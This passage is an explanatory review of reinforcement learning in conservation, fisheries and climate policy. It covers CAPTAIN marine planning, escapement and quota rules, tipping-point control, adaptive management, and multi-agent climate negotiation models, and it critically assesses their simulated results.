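In *Beyond Expected Value* (2026), Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues tested whether PPO could train CAPTAIN better than evolution strategies. They used data on 583 marine species around New Zealand and let the agent protect 17,000 cells of an 800 by 500 grid.

Unlike evolution strategies, PPO can use the reward at each step, but it requires the probability of each choice the agent made, and CAPTAIN selects the highest-scoring cells without randomness. The team therefore had the agent draw cells one at a time during training, without replacement, with higher-scoring cells more likely to be drawn. If three cells have chances in the ratio 5:3:2, the probability of drawing the first and then the second is 5/10 × 3/5, or 0.3.

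Multiplying a thousand such probabilities gives an extremely small number, which makes training unstable. The original version protected 1,000 cells per step, so the team reduced this to 50 and spread the choices over 340 steps. They then also ran evolution strategies with the smaller steps, to separate the effect of step size from that of the training method.

The table shows how many species are in each risk class at the end. Each row after the first comes from a single training run.

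| Training method | Cells per step | Near Threatened | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically Endangered | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 86 | 30 | 12 | 60 | – |
| Evolution strategies | 1,000 | 24 | 18 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Evolution strategies | 50 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 58 hours |
| PPO | 50 | 38 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 19 hours |
| PPO with range of outcomes | 50 | 28 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 43 hours |
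| PPO with worst-case objective | 50 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 55 hours |

When the agent chose 50 cells per step, both PPO and evolution strategies reduced the number of Endangered species from 12 to 0, but evolution strategies left four when it chose 1,000. This is probably because an agent that chooses 1,000 cells at once may select many that protect the same species. With smaller steps, it can check more often which species still need protection.

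PPO's advantage is speed. It took about a third as long as evolution strategies with the same step size, and its results were slightly worse. But each row reports only one training run, so a difference of a few species could easily be chance. Saving 39 hours on a single desktop computer matters little for a marine plan that takes years to negotiate, though it would help a team that needed to test many versions.

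Standard PPO estimates the average reward still to come. The version in the fifth row estimates a range of possible rewards, so it can be trained for bad outcomes as well as average ones. The worst-case objective in the last row uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. If four equally likely futures would save 10, 9, 8 and 1 species, the average is 7, but the CVaR for the worst quarter is 1. A planner who fears a disaster might prefer a plan that saves 6 species in every future, although its average is lower. To train for this, the team kept only the worst quarter of the episodes.

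The worst-case version was not clearly better. It left two species in the Endangered class, compared with none for the other version, but fewer in the Vulnerable and Near Threatened classes. It also trained on twice as many episodes per update, which may explain these differences.

The simulation had too little variation to properly test the worst-case objective. The team tested every trained rule with 10 different random patterns of disturbance, and each rule ended with exactly the same species counts all 10 times. There was only one climate scenario, and the disturbance was too mild to move any species into a different class. In the example above, all four futures would save the same number of species, so the worst quarter would equal the average. The result is therefore little evidence about whether CVaR would help in a sea with severe heatwaves. Quintero Ossa and colleagues plan to try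 several climate scenarios and stronger disturbance.

The table doesn't forecast when any species would recover, because the risk classes are the model's projections and the 340 steps don't correspond to years. The maps may be more useful to planners than the counts. The plan from PPO with a range of outcomes differs from the plan from evolution strategies in 48% of its cells, yet the two protect almost the same number of species. If very different plans can work about equally well, planners may be able to choose one that fishing communities prefer.

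### Adding what local people want

CAPTAIN's developers acknowledge that it has no good way to find out what those communities prefer. In *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues propose adding a fourth part to the reward, based on what local people say about draft plans. People could choose between two maps, mark places such as sacred sites and hunting grounds, or comment in their own words. The program would convert their answers into numbers and produce a new plan for another round of feedback. A planner would still have to decide how much weight to give this part relative to the species targets.

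Combining the answers is difficult because communities disagree. Suppose fishers rate plan A at 9 out of 10 and herders rate it at 1, while both groups rate plan B at 4. Plan A has the higher average, 5 against 4, but the herders would probably fight it. Silvestro and colleagues suggest choosing the plan with the highest score from its least satisfied group, which here is plan B. This protects minorities from losing everything to a larger group. But a group that dislikes every plan could determine the outcome for everyone else, so it matters a great deal who decides which groups count.

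The idea has not yet been tested in the field. The developers suggest first checking the software with language models that simulate local officials and residents, but they insist that the models can never replace the people who live there. They also expect communities to ask for benefits such as a share of tourism income, better security or stronger property rights in return for giving up land or hunting.

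## Fishing quotas and ecological tipping points: decisions repeated over time

The Hangzhou and Lake Malawi agents edit static maps. In a fishery, a manager sets a quota every year, and the fish left in the water determine how many there will be to catch the next year. RL suits problems like this. For the simplest fishery problems, mathematicians have worked out the best possible rule, so researchers can compare an agent with it. All the RL results below come from simulation. The adaptive management programmes described later are real, but they use older methods.

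### One year of a fishery

Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023), in *Pretty darn good control*, describe the standard model of a fish stock, logistic growth:

growth = r × S × (1 − S/K)

S is the weight of fish left after the fishing season, r is the growth rate when fish are scarce, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest stock the water can support. The stock grows fastest at half of K. It grows slowly when it is small, because few fish are breeding, and when it is near K, because the fish compete for food.

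If the reward is the total catch over many years, the best strategy is to keep the stock where it grows fastest. Under the constant-escapement rule, the manager does this by setting a target for escapement, the amount of fish that escape the nets. Boats may catch everything above the target, and the fishery closes when the stock is below it.

As an invented example, suppose that K is 1,000 tonnes and r is 0.4, so the target is 500 tonnes. One year goes like this:

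1. A survey finds 620 tonnes of fish.
2. The manager sets a quota of 120 tonnes, which leaves 500.
3. The remaining fish grow by 0.4 × 500 × (1 − 0.5) = 100 tonnes.
4. The next year starts with 600 tonnes, so the next quota is 100.

The fishery can then yield 100 tonnes every year, the most it can sustain. If disease cuts the stock to 460 tonnes, the manager closes the fishery for a year, and the stock grows to 559.

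Closures put crews out of work, which is why escapement rules are uncommon outside salmon fisheries. Managers more often let boats catch a constant share of the stock. In this example the best share is one sixth, which also yields 100 tonnes a year in the long run. After the disease, boats would still catch 77 tonnes, but the stock would reach only 478 tonnes the following year.

The discount factor γ changes the target. It pays to leave another tonne in the water only if its growth makes up for the delay, so the best escapement satisfies:

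γ × (1 + r − 2rS/K) = 1

With γ at 0.95, the target drops from 500 to 434 tonnes. For a slow-growing species with r = 0.05, no target above zero satisfies the equation, because 0.95 × 1.05 is less than 1. The agent would then earn the most reward by catching every fish in the first year. In a real fishery, the cost of finding the last few fish might prevent this, but the reward used here doesn't include costs.

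### An agent that nearly matched the best rule

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues used TD3, an RL algorithm for actions on a continuous scale, to train an agent on a simulated fishery with random variation in growth. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (2022) reports that each year the agent observed the stock and chose a quota between zero and twice the carrying capacity, and that its reward was the amount of fish caught. The agent never received the growth equation.

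Over 100 simulations, the agent's total reward was indistinguishable from that of the best escapement rule. The agent had learned to stop fishing when the stock fell below half the carrying capacity. Above that level, its quotas were slightly too low, especially for very large stocks. The simulations rarely produced such stocks, so the agent had little practice setting quotas for them, and better quotas would have added little to its total reward.

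This error is on the cautious side, but errors in rare situations can also lead to overfishing. When Montealegre-Mora and colleagues trained an agent with PPO on a one-species model, it recommended heavy fishing at some of the smallest stock sizes. They think the agent learned this early in training, when the stock was going to collapse anyway and catching the last fish added to the reward. Collapses then became so rare that the agent never unlearned it. A manager who checked only the average reward would miss this flaw, which matters most when the stock is close to collapse.

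The quota example tests RL on a problem whose answer was already known. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that exact dynamic programming, where it is possible, generally matches or beats RL in its simulations. The case for RL therefore depends on how well it performs on problems that exact methods can't solve.

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues also compared the agent's quotas with the history of Argentine hake. Between 1986 and 2014 the stock fell steeply, and catches fell only in proportion. The agent would have set much lower quotas in most years and eventually closed the fishery. Nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered under those quotas. The escapement rule also closes a fishery once the stock falls below the target, so the comparison supports stricter quotas more than it supports RL.

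### Keeping an ecosystem away from a tipping point

*Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) defines tipping points as critical values at which a system changes its long-term behaviour. For example, more fire and grazing can turn a forest into savanna. Many such changes are hard to undo because of hysteresis, which means the system tips back at a different point from where it first tipped.

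In the second example from Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, an environmental pressure, such as temperature, starts at 0.19 (in arbitrary units) and rises by a fixed amount each year. At about 0.215, the ecosystem collapses from a high state to a low one. To bring it back, the manager must reduce the pressure to 0.165, a reduction of about 0.05 even if the pressure passed the threshold by only 0.001. Random shocks can also cause the collapse before the pressure reaches the threshold.

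Each year the agent observes the state of the ecosystem and chooses how strongly to counteract the pressure. The reward is:

reward = b × X − c × A²

X is the state of the ecosystem, A is the size of the action, and b and c are constants. The cost grows with the square of A, so doubling the action in one year quadruples its cost. This favours small, steady efforts.

The agent's baseline for comparison was a steady-state rule that exactly cancels each year's deterioration, holding the pressure at 0.19. This rule left the ecosystem so close to the threshold that random shocks eventually tipped it in most of the 100 simulations. The agent spent far more at the start and moved the ecosystem further from the threshold. By about the 200th step, this early spending had paid off. When the ecosystem tipped anyway, the agent usually acted strongly enough to bring it back, but in 3 of the 100 simulations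 the damage became so severe that the agent no longer acted to reverse it.

Stopping makes sense if only the reward matters, because a rescue can cost more than the benefits it restores. A conservation agency might have a legal duty to keep trying, which would have to be added as a constraint. The long wait is also a political problem because each step is a year, so voters would pay the extra cost for generations before the plan came out ahead.

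The steady-state rule is a weak baseline. A manager could spend heavily for a few years to bring the pressure just below 0.165, then hold it there. At that level the low state is no longer stable, so the ecosystem should recover from a random collapse by itself. The study doesn't test such a rule. Its result is good evidence for acting early, but it doesn't show that doing so requires a neural network.

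Lapeyrolerie and colleagues had no known optimum to compare with the agent's learned rule, though they take the kinks in the rule as a sign that it isn't optimal. They argue that the changing pressure rules out the classical methods, which seems too strong. If the manager can also observe the pressure, it becomes a second state variable, and dynamic programming can handle two. Solving the problem that way would show how far the agent is from the best rule.

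The risk of tipping doesn't always justify more caution. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2025) reviews earlier theory on this. In a 1988 model by William Reed, where tipping means total collapse, the best harvest can be either more cautious or more aggressive than it would be without the risk. Aggressive harvesting can make sense because fish saved for later may be lost anyway. In a 2011 model by Stephen Polasky and colleagues, where tipping only slows the stock's growth, the best harvest is always more cautious. How cautiously an agent harvests therefore depends partly on how its simulator models the ecosystem after tipping.

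### When a rough answer to a better model wins

Exact methods need models that are simpler than real ecosystems. In *Pretty darn good control*, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues ask when an approximate solution to a more realistic model beats an exact solution to a simple one. They test PPO agents and the two classical rules in four simulated ecosystems.

| Ecosystem | Species fished | Result |
|---|---|---|
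| One species with a tipping point | 1 | Agent and escapement rule similar, constant share much worse |
| Three species | 1 | All similar |
| Three species | 2 | Agent best, then constant share, then escapement |
| Three species, one growing more slowly over time | 2 | Agent best, then constant share, then escapement |

Each run lasted up to 200 years. It ended early, with a penalty, if any species fell below 0.05 on a scale where natural populations range from 0.5 to 1.

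In the three-species ecosystems, a predator eats the two other species, which also compete with each other. Most runs that ended early did so because the predator nearly died out. The agent learned to catch less of both prey species when the predator became scarce. The escapement rule is the best rule for fishing a single species, but it came last when boats fished both prey species. It sets catches based only on the number of each fished species, so it kept removing the predator's food.

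When boats fished only one of the three species, all the rules did about equally well, so adding species to the model was not enough to give the agent an advantage. The comparison was fairly generous to the classical rules, because the researchers tuned them on the three-species model itself. But they didn't try a simple rule that takes the predator into account, for example by closing both fisheries when the predator's population falls below a set level. Such a rule might achieve much of the agent's gain and would be far easier to explain to fishing crews.

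The agent also had exact counts of all three species, and boats caught exactly what it recommended. No real fishery works like this.

### Walleye: extra information helps with one goal

A later study, *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024), allows for errors in the survey. It simulates walleye, a freshwater fish that anglers catch in about 30 specially managed lakes in Alberta, Canada. In the simulation, each year has a 2.5% chance of an exceptional generation, with 10 to 30 times the usual number of young. The manager receives an estimate of the stock with a typical error of 10%.

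The researchers compared five rules on three goals. The first is total catch. The second favours steady catches by raising each year's catch to the power of 0.6, so a catch twice as large counts only 1.5 times as much. The third counts only fish over ten years old, for anglers who want trophies. The table gives the average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Large fish |
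|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Canada's default rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Default rule, optimised | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Neural network, stock only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Neural network, stock and mean weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

Canada's default rule bans fishing when the stock is below one level, raises the share of the stock that may be caught as the stock grows towards a second level, and keeps that share constant above it. Optimising the rule's three settings increased the total catch by about 11%, and the neural networks could not improve on this. In this simulation, RL gave no further benefit to a manager who wants a high total catch or steady catches.

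For large fish, the network that was also given the mean weight of the fish scored about 30% higher than any other rule. A thousand small fish can weigh as much as a few hundred big ones, so a manager needs to know the mean weight, not just the total, to decide whether to wait. After an exceptional generation, the network stopped fishing until the fish had grown, then took up to 75% of the catchable stock in a year.

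The network that observed only the stock did no better than catching a constant share of it, so the gain depends on also measuring the mean weight of the fish. The study doesn't test a simple rule that uses mean weight, such as fishing only when it exceeds a threshold. The goal also doesn't account for years without fishing, which anglers might resent.

One result in the table suggests that the optimisation was imperfect. A constant share is the default rule with both stock levels set to zero, so a thorough search should have found settings that scored at least 96 on large fish. The optimised rule scored only 89. Either the search missed better settings or its limits excluded them. Small differences between the rules may therefore reflect how well each was tuned.

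### Adaptive management

Environmental agencies have their own method for learning from repeated decisions, called adaptive management. Managers act, monitor the results, and revise their models and decisions. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a programme that the US Fish and Wildlife Service has used since 1995 to regulate duck hunting. Every year the agency compares several population models with new counts and gives more weight to the models that predicted well.

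The fishery from the earlier example shows why this can be difficult. Suppose that two models fit the past data equally well.

| Model | r | K (tonnes) | Recommended escapement | Growth from 500 tonnes | Growth from 700 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 84 |
| B | 0.267 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 121 |

If model A is correct, a manager who follows model B will keep the fishery closed forever, because the stock will never exceed 1,000 tonnes. But as long as the manager leaves 500 tonnes each year, both models make the same prediction, so no amount of monitoring can show which is correct. Boettiger (2022) makes the related argument that the model with better predictions doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

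In passive adaptive management, the manager chooses what currently seems best and learns from whatever happens. In active adaptive management, the manager also makes some choices in order to learn. For example, the manager could leave 700 tonnes for a year, after which model A predicts a stock of 784 tonnes and model B predicts 821. Learning would still be slow. If the models start out equally likely and the survey has a typical error of 80 tonnes, or about 10%, a count of 790 raises the probability of A from 50% to only 52%.

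*Adaptive management for recreational fisheries* (2026) discusses real cases of both approaches, including zoning on the Great Barrier Reef and fish stocking in Germany and British Columbia.

Chapman and colleagues argue that the formal version of adaptive management can't handle enough complexity. On the Tallapoosa River in the United States, managers spent nearly a decade adjusting the flow from a hydropower dam to protect river species. To make the calculation possible, they reduced the river to three states and four flow patterns, and people still dispute which flow is best. A proposed plan for horseshoe crabs in Delaware Bay, whose numbers affect migrating shorebirds, considers only two competing models. The duck models leave out climate change, which makes them less and less useful. Managers often rely on experience and rules of thumb instead.

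The paper argues that RL could help because an agent can train on simulators with many species, a changing climate and a wide choice of actions. The agent could also learn from historical records, though these include only the outcomes of decisions managers actually made. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't test this approach in an ecosystem.

The combination would probably need to keep the models that adaptive management uses. Monitoring a fishery gives one new result a year, while the walleye agent trained on six million simulated years. New data can therefore do little to train an agent directly, but researchers can use them to improve the simulator and then retrain the agent on it. Explicit models are also easier to dispute, because a fishing crew can challenge an estimate of K but can't do much with the weights of a neural network.

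### When the real ecosystem differs from the simulator

A surrogate like Project Resilience's can learn badly, but a simulator that scientists wrote by hand can also be wrong. Chapman and colleagues warn that strategies learned in one environment rarely work after even small changes to it. The agent may rely on details such as the units of measurement or the length of an episode.

*Pretty darn good control* includes a stability test in which the researchers randomly altered the ecosystem's parameters, typically by up to 20%, and retrained the agent for each altered ecosystem. The retrained agents kept their advantage over the escapement rule. This shows that RL works in many similar simulators, but not that an agent trained in one of them can manage another.

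Which of the classical rules is safer depends on whether the growth rate or the stock count is wrong. If the manager in the earlier example believes that the growth rate r is 0.4 but it is really 0.2, the escapement rule is safer. It still leaves 500 tonnes, and the catch falls to 50 tonnes a year, the most the stock can sustain, whereas a constant share of one sixth would gradually drive the stock to zero. If r is correct but a survey finds 682 tonnes when there are only 620, the constant share is safer, because its quota is only 10% too high, while the escapement rule sets a quota of 182 tonnes, which is 52% too high. *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management* (Memarzadeh and Boettiger, 2018) proposes including measurement error in the optimisation itself.

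A common remedy is a more cautious rule. If the manager cuts the constant share to 80% of its best value, the long-run catch falls by about 5% when r is 0.4. If r is really 0.2, the stock settles at about 266 tonnes and doesn't collapse. The sacrifice can be larger in a complex ecosystem. In the hardest of the four simulations, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues found that a sufficiently reduced share prevented most near-extinctions but lowered the reward considerably.

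Researchers can also build caution into the optimisation. Woodward and Tomberlin (2014) set bounds on a fishery model's uncertain parameters, based on the data and the desired degree of precaution. Worst-case objectives, such as the one Quintero Ossa and colleagues tried, have a similar purpose. Another option is to choose quotas that are likely to work across many possible futures. According to the MIT Darwin Project's *Artificial intelligence helps manage global fisheries*, a team did this with data on 109 fish populations, using projections from a population model fitted to past data, and outperformed the usual approaches.

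For RL, the most direct remedy is to train the agent on many different simulators. *POMDP inference and robust solution via deep reinforcement learning* (2023) did this for railway maintenance, drawing a new model of track deterioration for every episode. Across 100,000 simulations with uncertain models, the agent did significantly better than one trained without this variation. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues think RL will probably need such training to manage fisheries successfully, but they left it for future work because of the amount of computation required. The training also works only if the set of simulators includes something close to the real ecosystem. If none of them has a tipping point, nothing in the training rewards the agent for avoiding one.

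Continued monitoring can reveal some of the remaining errors. If r is really 0.2, the stock will keep growing less than expected, and after enough surveys the manager will notice. Tipping points are harder to detect this way. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) considers a manager who doesn't know how far a stock can fall before it tips. The manager learns more about where the tipping point is only when the stock falls below its previous low, and that fall may itself tip the stock.

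## Climate and economy simulators: searching for emissions policies

Climate policy affects every industry for a century or more, so a program that searches for a good policy needs a simulator of both the climate and the economy. Economists call such a simulator an integrated assessment model (IAM). Governments already use some IAMs. The United States, for example, has used DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus introduced in 1992, to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm done by emitting one more tonne of CO2. The searches described below are newer, and all their results come from simulation.

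### What the model contains

JUSTICE, which Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, built at Delft University of Technology, has the usual parts. For each region and year, it calculates:

1. **Gross output**, from labour, capital and technology.
2. **Emissions**, from output, the carbon intensity of the economy and the share of emissions that the region chooses to cut.
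3. **Temperature**, from the emissions of all regions together.
4. **Damage**, the share of output that the region loses to warming.
5. **Abatement cost**, the price of cutting emissions.

Two subtractions then combine climate and economy:

net output = gross output − damage − abatement cost

If a region produces $10 trillion, loses $300 billion to warming and spends $200 billion on cutting emissions, its net output is $9.5 trillion. Any harm that the damage estimate leaves out, such as the extinction of a species with no market value, counts as zero.

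Cutting emissions becomes more expensive as the cuts deepen. In JUSTICE, the cost of cutting a share m of emissions is proportional to (a/2)m² + (b/5)m⁵, where a and b vary by region. Doubling the cut multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 32. Emissions from farming and forestry come from a fixed scenario, so a policy search using the model can't choose to plant a forest instead of closing a power station. The land-use systems in earlier sections have the opposite limitation, since they can change land use but not emissions from energy.

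### What a loss in 50 years is worth today

Abatement costs money now, while most of the damage it prevents would come decades later. To add up amounts from different years, the model converts each one to its value today by dividing it by (1 + d)ᵗ, where d is the discount rate and t is the number of years from now. For example, a $1,000 billion loss from warming in 50 years counts as a loss of $1,000 billion / (1 + d)⁵⁰ today.

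| Discount rate | Value of the loss today |
|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 billion |
| 1% | $608 billion |
| 3% | $228 billion |
| 5% | $87 billion |

If preventing the loss costs $300 billion now, the plan is worth $308 billion more than it costs at a discount rate of 1%, and $72 billion less at 3%. It breaks even at about 2.4%, so two economists who agree on everything about the climate could still disagree on the plan if they use different discount rates.

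Economists usually build the rate from impatience, a preference for benefits sooner, and growth, which counts because an extra dollar matters less to richer people. A common simple version adds the two, so impatience of 1% a year and growth of 2% give a rate of 3%. Someone who thinks impatience is unfair to people not yet born would use 2%, and the plan in the example would pass. The growth part is also uncertain, since severe warming could leave future people poorer.

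In *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019) cite the economist Robert Pindyck's point that two established integrated assessment models (IAMs) give widely different results, mainly because they use different discount rates. They add that there is no uniform theory for choosing the rate.

### Evolutionary search on En-ROADS

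En-ROADS is a free online simulator the nonprofit Climate Interactive developed with MIT Sloan. According to MIT Sloan's *Climate Strategy for Leaders* (2026), more than 492,000 people in 185 countries, including over 170 members of Congress, have used it or its sister model, C-ROADS. When a user changes policies or assumptions, the simulator recalculates emissions and temperature. Users can change taxes, subsidies, carbon pricing, energy efficiency, technological innovation and the fuel mix, among other things, according to Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS User Guide*. The model covers the world as a whole, and Climate Interactive explains that it doesn't assume people make optimal decisions.

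Users normally search for a good combination of policies by trial and error. The Project Resilience team has built an add-on called Decision Making for Climate Change, which chooses the policies using the evolutionary approach from the team's land-use system. The team's *Energy Policies Optimization* lists four quantities to minimise: temperature change, the cost of energy, government spending and the reduction in energy demand. The last treats lower energy use as a drawback, although some users would consider it a benefit. The starting point is either a standard scenario for population and economic growth or one that the user defines.

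A user could apply a temperature target as a constraint on the Pareto front. For example, a limit of 2.3°C would rule out every plan with more warming, and the user would then compare the energy costs and government spending of the remaining plans.

The University of Texas at Austin says the team is "working towards" a program that would find policies after the user picks a temperature and preferred trade-offs. Cognizant's *Project Resilience* describes a tool that already generates scenarios for people to compare and customise. The tool's existence is well established, but its performance is not, because neither announcement reports a recommended set of policies, the temperature it reached or a comparison with what people find by hand.

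According to the project page, En-ROADS evaluates the decisions. This should avoid the main weakness of the land-use study, where only a surrogate scored the plans, but the search can still exploit errors in En-ROADS. Automation may also make the simulator less useful for teaching. MIT Sloan cites peer-reviewed studies in which people understood climate issues better after using En-ROADS, and users who are given a finished plan may learn less than those who find one by working through poor ones.

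### A world with three variables

RL reached climate policy through much simpler models. Strnad and colleagues, most of them at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, trained an agent on AYS, a model of the whole world with three variables:

- **A** is the carbon in the air above pre-industrial levels, in billions of tonnes (GtC).
- **Y** is yearly economic output.
- **S** is accumulated knowledge of renewable energy, which makes that energy cheaper.

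The agent must keep A below 345 GtC and Y above $40 trillion. Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2025) reuse the model in *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with reinforcement learning explored socio-environmental simulations*, starting with A at 240 GtC and Y at $70 trillion. At that starting point, fossil fuels release about 10 GtC a year and nature removes 4.8 GtC. Without intervention, A would reach its limit in a little over 20 years.

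The economy grows at a basic rate of 3% a year, minus 0.00857 percentage points for every GtC of excess carbon. At 240 GtC, climate damage cuts growth by about 2.1 points, to 0.9%. The agent can halve the basic growth rate (which the researchers call degrowth), support an energy transition through carbon taxes and renewable subsidies, do both, or do neither. Degrowth lowers the basic rate to 1.5%, less than the damage, so the economy immediately begins to shrink. This slows emissions but moves the world towards the $40 trillion minimum.

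Strnad and colleagues used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the total future reward of each action in the current state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one to explore.

### Two rewards and two futures

The researchers tried two rewards. The survival reward gives the agent 1 point for each step within both limits and 0 otherwise. Some agents trained on it reached a green future, with no excess carbon and ever-growing output and renewable knowledge. Others stayed close to the limits in a fossil-fuel economy with no renewable knowledge, where they had to intervene forever and could no longer reach the green future. Both outcomes earn 1 point per step, so the survival reward does not favor the green one.

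The second reward measures the distance from the limits. After enough training, agents with this reward always reached the green future. They first combined degrowth with the energy transition, then switched mainly to the energy transition before output fell too far. The timing of this switch was critical, because the world ended up in the fossil-fuel economy if renewable knowledge was still too low at that point.

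The team also tested a model with seven variables, including population, capital and the carbon in plants. The successful agent protected nature throughout and subsidised renewables most of the time. It delayed the carbon tax because an immediate tax would have pushed consumption below the minimum of $7,850 per person. It dropped the tax once renewables had become cheap.

At an intermediate stage of training, the agent often did nothing between years 20 and 60, and the world crossed the carbon limit after year 100. It learned to act early only after many more episodes. The discount factor of 0.96 probably made early action harder to learn. If each step is a year, that equals a discount rate of about 4.2%, so losing every survival point after year 100 lowers the total by only 1.7%. Strnad and colleagues argue that fixed limits are easier to justify than an economist's welfare formula, but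 the discount factor brings back part of the problem they wanted to avoid.

With still more training, the success rate fell again. The researchers suspect that the agent's stored examples were by then mostly from later years, so it forgot how to handle the crucial first ones. Errors in its observations also greatly reduced its performance in the larger model, a serious weakness because real measurements of the climate and economy are never exact.

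### What reaching the green future shows

An earlier study that divided the possible states of AYS into a grid had concluded that such paths were impossible. Strnad and colleagues found them, and anyone can check a path by running the equations. This is evidence that RL can find solutions another method missed, at least in this model.

The result is much weaker as evidence about climate policy. The green future exists because the equations let renewable knowledge and economic output grow without limit, and minerals, land and labour never run short. The agent also controls growth and taxes for the whole world, which no government does.

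Even the advice about degrowth depends on uncertain numbers. If climate damage were half as large, degrowth at the starting point would leave the economy growing by about 0.5% a year instead of shrinking by 0.6%. The agent could then use degrowth for longer, and the timing of the change might matter less. Before taking the recommendation seriously, a planner would need to know whether it holds under different assumptions like these. The researchers present the study as a proof of concept and say they are interested in the strategies rather than in letting an agent make real decisions.

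### Negotiating without a world government

Suppose each of ten identical regions can spend $10 billion to prevent $30 billion of climate damage, with the benefit spread evenly across all ten. A region that acts alone pays $10 billion and gets back $3 billion. If all ten act, each gains $20 billion after costs. But a region that lets the other nine pay gains $27 billion, so every region would prefer not to act, a problem that doesn't arise when a single agent sets policy for all ten.

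In *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2022) built RICE-N, an integrated assessment model (IAM), to search for negotiation rules that lead selfish regions to cut emissions. Each region is a separate agent that chooses how much to save, how far to cut emissions, what to trade and which tariffs to impose. Each agent is rewarded for consuming domestic and foreign goods. Before making these choices, the regions negotiate under rules that a researcher can change.

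The basic version enforces agreements with action masks, the method that kept new farms off the Lake Malawi shore. If a region agrees to cut emissions by at least 20%, the program blocks every smaller cut. Zhang and colleagues consider this less realistic, because no world authority can enforce agreements this way. In a non-binding version, regions can see who broke an agreement and learn to punish them. In the example above, a tariff that cost a region more than $7 billion would make cooperation its best choice. But the tariff also limits the punishing regions' own imports, so they need a reason to carry out the threat.

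In their 2022 paper, Zhang and colleagues invited other researchers to compete to design the best negotiation rules. One proposal, *Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations* (2023), would build on existing trade groups to form blocs similar to customs unions, whose members would have to cut emissions. Zhang and colleagues fitted RICE-N to real data, but the regions in its public version are fictitious. A rule that succeeded in the model would therefore give negotiators an idea to examine, but it couldn't be used to predict what India or the United States would sign.

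### When the agents want different things

Rudd-Jones and colleagues divided AYS among several agents. Each has its own output and renewable knowledge, but they share one atmosphere. Each agent trains independently with PPO and doesn't observe the others' economies.

When every agent was rewarded for staying far from the limits, six agents reached the green future in 91% of test episodes and eight agents in 90%, compared with 88% for a single agent that had less training. When the agents started from different positions and had twice as much training, the figures rose to 93% and 94%. Nobody programmed the agents to cooperate, but rewarding each one for its distance from a shared carbon limit already gives it a strong incentive to do so. The test adds up the output of all agents, so it doesn't show how equally they share the wealth.

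In another experiment, the researchers reduced the climate damage to one of two agents. That agent earned more, and the pair reached the green future less often, although both were still rewarded for avoiding the limits. The less affected agent behaved much like one that cared only about economic output. When some agents had opposing rewards, such as maximising output, good futures were "rarely reached".

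These experiments suggest that high success rates with cooperative agents are weak evidence of how real negotiations would go. But failure among competing agents doesn't prove that real countries would fail, because these agents cannot make treaties, offer payments or impose tariffs, and the training method may have missed a solution. Rudd-Jones and colleagues also included agents rewarded for increasing carbon in the air, which they acknowledge is slightly unrealistic.

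### Twelve regions and 22 plans

JUSTICE has more economic detail but assumes more cooperation. Biswas and colleagues grouped 57 regions into 12 agents, each of which chooses a savings rate and an emissions cut every year from 2015 to 2300. All 12 receive the same two rewards, global net output and 1 divided by the global temperature rise. They trained the agents with PPO for 100 weightings of the two rewards and kept 22 plans for which no other plan did better on one reward without doing worse on the other.

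The temperature reward gives the agent less for preventing a degree of warming when the world is hotter. Lowering warming from 4°C to 3°C adds 0.083 to the reward, while lowering it from 3°C to 2°C adds 0.167. Many damage estimates assume the reverse, that each further degree does more harm than the last. The damage included in net output partly corrects this, but a simple limit on temperature would be easier to defend.

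Biswas and colleagues report that their compromise plan slightly beats the plan from the standard model RICE50+ on both output and average temperature. The results aren't directly comparable, because the two models simulate the climate differently and RICE50+ maximises a measure of welfare rather than output and temperature. The compromise plan also ends at about 3.5°C in 2300, well above RICE50+'s own projection. Running the RICE50+ plan inside JUSTICE would show whether the compromise plan is better.

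The compromise plan also spreads emissions more evenly among the 12 regions than RICE50+ does, although neither reward includes this as a goal. The measure ignores population, so equal emissions per region do not mean equal emissions per person. The researchers say that fair plans need an explicit equity objective. They also call the rapid early cuts infeasible and do not recommend a policy. They present the set of alternatives for negotiators to discuss, and plan user studies to learn which parts negotiators would find useful.

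### A faster climate model

A detailed climate model can make this kind of training impractically slow. In *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues (2026) used CICERO-SCM, which calculates the effect of 40 gases and takes about 0.4 seconds per call, so a million calls take more than four and a half days. They ran it on 20,000 possible emissions paths and trained a surrogate model on the results. On a graphics processor, the surrogate is about 1,000 times faster than CICERO-SCM, and its typical temperature error is about 0.0004°C. Using it made training the climate agents more than 100 times faster.

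Lassen and colleagues then ran the emissions from the learned plans through the original simulator, a check that the Project Resilience land-use paper doesn't report. The surrogate and the original simulator ranked the plans almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.99. The team could also train four agents directly on the original simulator, which led to the same decisions as training on the surrogate. Training ten agents this way would have taken too long, so in that case only the check on the finished plans supports the surrogate.

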